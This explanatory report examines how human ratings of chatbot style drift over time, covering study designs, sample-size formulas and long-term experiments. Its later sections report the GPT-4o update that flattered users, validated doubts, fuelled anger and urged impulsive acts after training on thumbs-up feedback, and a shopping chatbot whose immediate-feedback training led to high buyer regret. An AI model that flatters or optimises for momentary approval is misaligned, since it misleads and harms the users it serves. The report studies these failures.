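| Authorship penalty | Falls among raters who know the word as a sign of AI | Fewer, mainly among those with the word | The fall shrinks if raters learn that a person wrote both versions |
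| Satiation | Falls among raters who have read the word often, whatever they associate it with | Fewer, mainly among those with the word | The fall remains if raters learn that a person wrote both versions |
| Higher bar | Stays the same | Fewer, with or without the word | Raters also reject more answers in unrelated pairs |
| Change of raters | Falls overall, but not among returning raters | Could go either way | The fall disappears among raters with similar backgrounds and experience |
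| Sensitization during the task | Falls in the course of a session | Fewer towards the end | Raters switch away from the word in hidden repeats |

Raters' guesses about authorship can't show on their own whether raters penalize answers for being written by AI, because a rater who dislikes an answer may blame AI afterwards, as some book reviewers seem to do. The company therefore needs to change what raters believe about who wrote the answers. It could pay writers to produce both versions of some pairs, then tell a random half of the raters that a person wrote them. This would be true, but some raters might not believe it, so the company should check whether they do.

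The record of exposure has a similar weakness, because people who read a lot of AI text differ from others in many ways. An experiment could avoid this by randomly varying how often "delve" appears in people's chatbot answers for a month, and separately warning a random half of them that chatbots overuse it. Everyone would then judge the same pairs. If frequent exposure turns people against the word with or without the warning, satiation is the likely cause. If the warning turns people against it even when they rarely saw it, the authorship penalty is more likely. The warning might also make people notice repetition they would have overlooked, so the two effects could reinforce each other.

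Chen and colleagues propose a comparable experiment to test whether using stronger AI raises people's standards. Researchers would give people stronger or weaker AI to work with, ask them to rate the same saved answers, and ask again after a delay to see how long the effect lasts. They also suggest using answers with known flaws. If raters have become more attentive, they should find more of the flaws, whereas a higher standard alone would make them reject more answers without finding more flaws.

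A change of raters can be hard to recognize even when a study includes both newcomers and returning raters. Suppose each group supplies half of the judgements in the last round, and returning raters choose "delve" 54% of the time while newcomers choose it 46% of the time. The average is 50%, and most of the fall from earlier rounds comes from the newcomers. They may always have disliked the word, or they may have turned against it before they joined. To help tell these apart, researchers could ask newcomers when they began using chatbots and compare them with first-round raters who had similar experience when they joined.

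### How many judgements it takes

To compare two rounds with separate groups of raters, the company needs this many judgements in each round:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares choosing "delve" in the two rounds. The 1.96 sets the chance of reporting a change when there is none at 5%. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real change from p₁ to p₂. To detect a fall from 55% to 50%, each round needs about 1,560 judgements.

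The formula assumes that every judgement is independent. Twenty judgements by one person are not, because someone who dislikes "delve" in one pair will probably dislike it in the next. A common correction multiplies the number by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of judgements per rater and ρ is the correlation between two judgements by the same rater. With 20 judgements each and a correlation of only 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, so the company needs about 3,040 judgements from 152 people.

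"Delve" may suit one sentence and spoil another, so thousands of judgements on the same ten pairs give a precise result for those pairs but a poor one for the word in general. Using the same raters and pairs in every round removes part of this uncertainty, because lasting differences between people or sentences cancel when the change between rounds is calculated, although differences in how much people change their minds do not.

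Events can also affect everyone at once. When Chen and colleagues allowed for influences shared by all votes in a week, the standard error of their main estimate rose from 0.07 to 0.18 percentage points a month. Discarding about 85% of the votes would have had the same effect. A company that collected a whole round of feedback in the week of a viral post about "delve" could mistake a brief reaction for a lasting one, however many people it asked. It should spread each round over several weeks. It should also limit how many judgements one person can contribute, because in the arena the most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes on frozen pairs.

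Comparing "delve" with the other ornate word takes more judgements. To detect that "delve" fell by five points while the other word stayed at 55%, the company needs about 3,100 independent judgements for each word in each round, or about 12,500 in all. A study of "delve" alone needs 3,100 in total.

### What a single comparison misses

Even a perfectly balanced set of short pairs cannot measure the effect of repetition across a long text. Raters have to compare whole documents, such as two versions of a report, one that uses "rather than" once and one that uses it eight times. They should also judge some of the sentences containing the phrase on their own. If they like each sentence but prefer the report with fewer uses, the problem is the repetition.

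Reactions to many conversations take longer to measure. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to five versions of a Llama chatbot. The researchers had adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions warm and personal and others cool and formal. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks and rated it each time on scales from 0 to 100.

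In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cool ones. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points, because ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points a session and ratings of the cool ones rose by 0.19. Helpfulness ratings did not differ between the two, and this did not change significantly over the month. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences, like those typically used in training, overestimate people's long-term approval of warmth.

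Participants knew from the start that they were talking to AI, so this resembles satiation more than an authorship penalty. But they may also have come to see the warmth as insincere. The warm versions were still ahead at the end, so a company that relied on the first ratings would have chosen the more engaging versions but overestimated their advantage.

The same design could test a chatbot's favourite phrases. It would need many people, because someone who uses one version for a month gives only one independent judgement of the whole month. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, 89% completed the four weeks, and a two-year study would probably keep far fewer. If people who are tired of chatbots leave first, those who remain will make the style look more popular than it is.

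A second group of 1,506 people had only one conversation and returned a month later. Comparing the two groups is useful for studying satiation, because time passes for both but only one keeps talking to the chatbot. A study of satiation should assign people to the groups at random, however, which Kirk and colleagues did not do.

Asking too soon can also exaggerate an effect. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports experiments in which sharing emotions with an AI made people more likely to choose an AI over a human for future emotional conversations. Participants made that choice immediately after the conversation, so the researchers could not tell whether the change would last. They therefore ran a month-long randomized experiment with OpenAI.

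Ratings of a chatbot may miss some harms. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) combines a study of 12 sessions over three weeks with one in which people tried three styles of chatbot and chose which to continue with. The effect in its title is on how people experience interacting with each other, so someone could enjoy every answer from the chatbot and still be worse off.

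### Asking again after people have used the answer

A person can also judge an answer differently after acting on it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one shopping chatbot on immediate feedback and another on feedback given after a simulated outcome, using an AI model as the judge for both. They then had 200 people shop for products that met a given requirement, such as an 8K screen. People rated their chatbot after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again.

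| Chatbot trained on | Satisfaction before the outcome (out of 5) | Satisfaction after the outcome (out of 5) | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Feedback after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The two chatbots' immediate ratings were nearly the same. Later ratings fell because people had learned a fact about the product, so the experiment doesn't show that their tastes changed. For an ornate email, the corresponding fact would be how the recipient reacted.

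Gebreegziabher and colleagues built a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot conversation after it ends, and again when they have an email open with similar wording. Over two weeks, eight people rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Their trust in the answer changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of them. One participant had confidently emailed colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, and one of them pointed out that the policy had been repealed.

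The study had eight participants, and the fall was statistically significant for only one of the five qualities measured, so it is more a test of the method than of people's preferences. A matching email also doesn't prove that the user acted on the answer. To learn about style, a company would need to ask the recipient too, because the sender may never find out that a word like "delve" put people off replying.

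### The ChatGPT update that users seemed to like

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI withdrew within days of its release. The update had done well with the users who tried it. But the version that finished rolling out on 25 April flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

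Among other changes, OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably made the problem worse, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers. This early assessment doesn't isolate the effect of the clicks.

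Before the release, the standard tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions. On 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

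OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. It promises to weight long-term satisfaction heavily but doesn't explain how to measure it. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was improving how it measures long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment".

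The timing suggests that waiting longer was only part of the remedy. OpenAI reversed the update within days, and its own testers had felt something was wrong before the release. They had spent a long time with the model and were judging its general manner, while users were rating individual answers. The case therefore supports asking people about a chatbot's overall behaviour more than it shows that tastes change gradually. OpenAI has since said it will block a release over concerns like those its testers had, even when user tests look good, and that it plans to let volunteers try some models earlier.

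Measuring behaviour over a longer period does not help if the company measures the wrong thing. The Decoder, summarizing an investigation by *The New York Times*, reports that one version of the planned update did best in user tests because people came back more often. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that this version was too sycophantic. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, 23% of participants became sadder over the month about ending their conversations while liking the chatbot less. A company that counted only return visits could mistake these people for satisfied users.

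### Whose judgement to follow

Suppose a study finds that 60% of founders prefer the ornate version of an email when ChatGPT first writes it, but only 45% still do a week after sending it. The study also finds that 55% of investors prefer the ornate version if they believe the founder wrote it, and 30% if they know ChatGPT did. Even if all four figures were accurate, a company choosing one default style for such emails would still have to decide which figure to follow.

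The founder is the company's customer, but the email exists to persuade the investor, which is a good reason to count the investor's reaction.

The later judgement benefits from experience, but more experience is not always better. A rater who has compared hundreds of sentences containing "delve" may notice the word far more than an ordinary user would. Current standards may also reflect real changes in what people need. Chen and colleagues therefore advise against removing all drift from ratings, and recommend reporting one measure against a fixed standard and another against the current one. A developer who gives old data less weight is already favouring the current standard.

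Whether raters should know who wrote a text depends on why the company thinks readers penalize AI writing. Blind ratings keep a false belief about dashes from counting against a clear sentence. But an investor who wants to know how a founder thinks has a reason to care who wrote the founder's email. If the company trains only on blind ratings, its model will write emails that work best when the investor doesn't know an AI wrote them.
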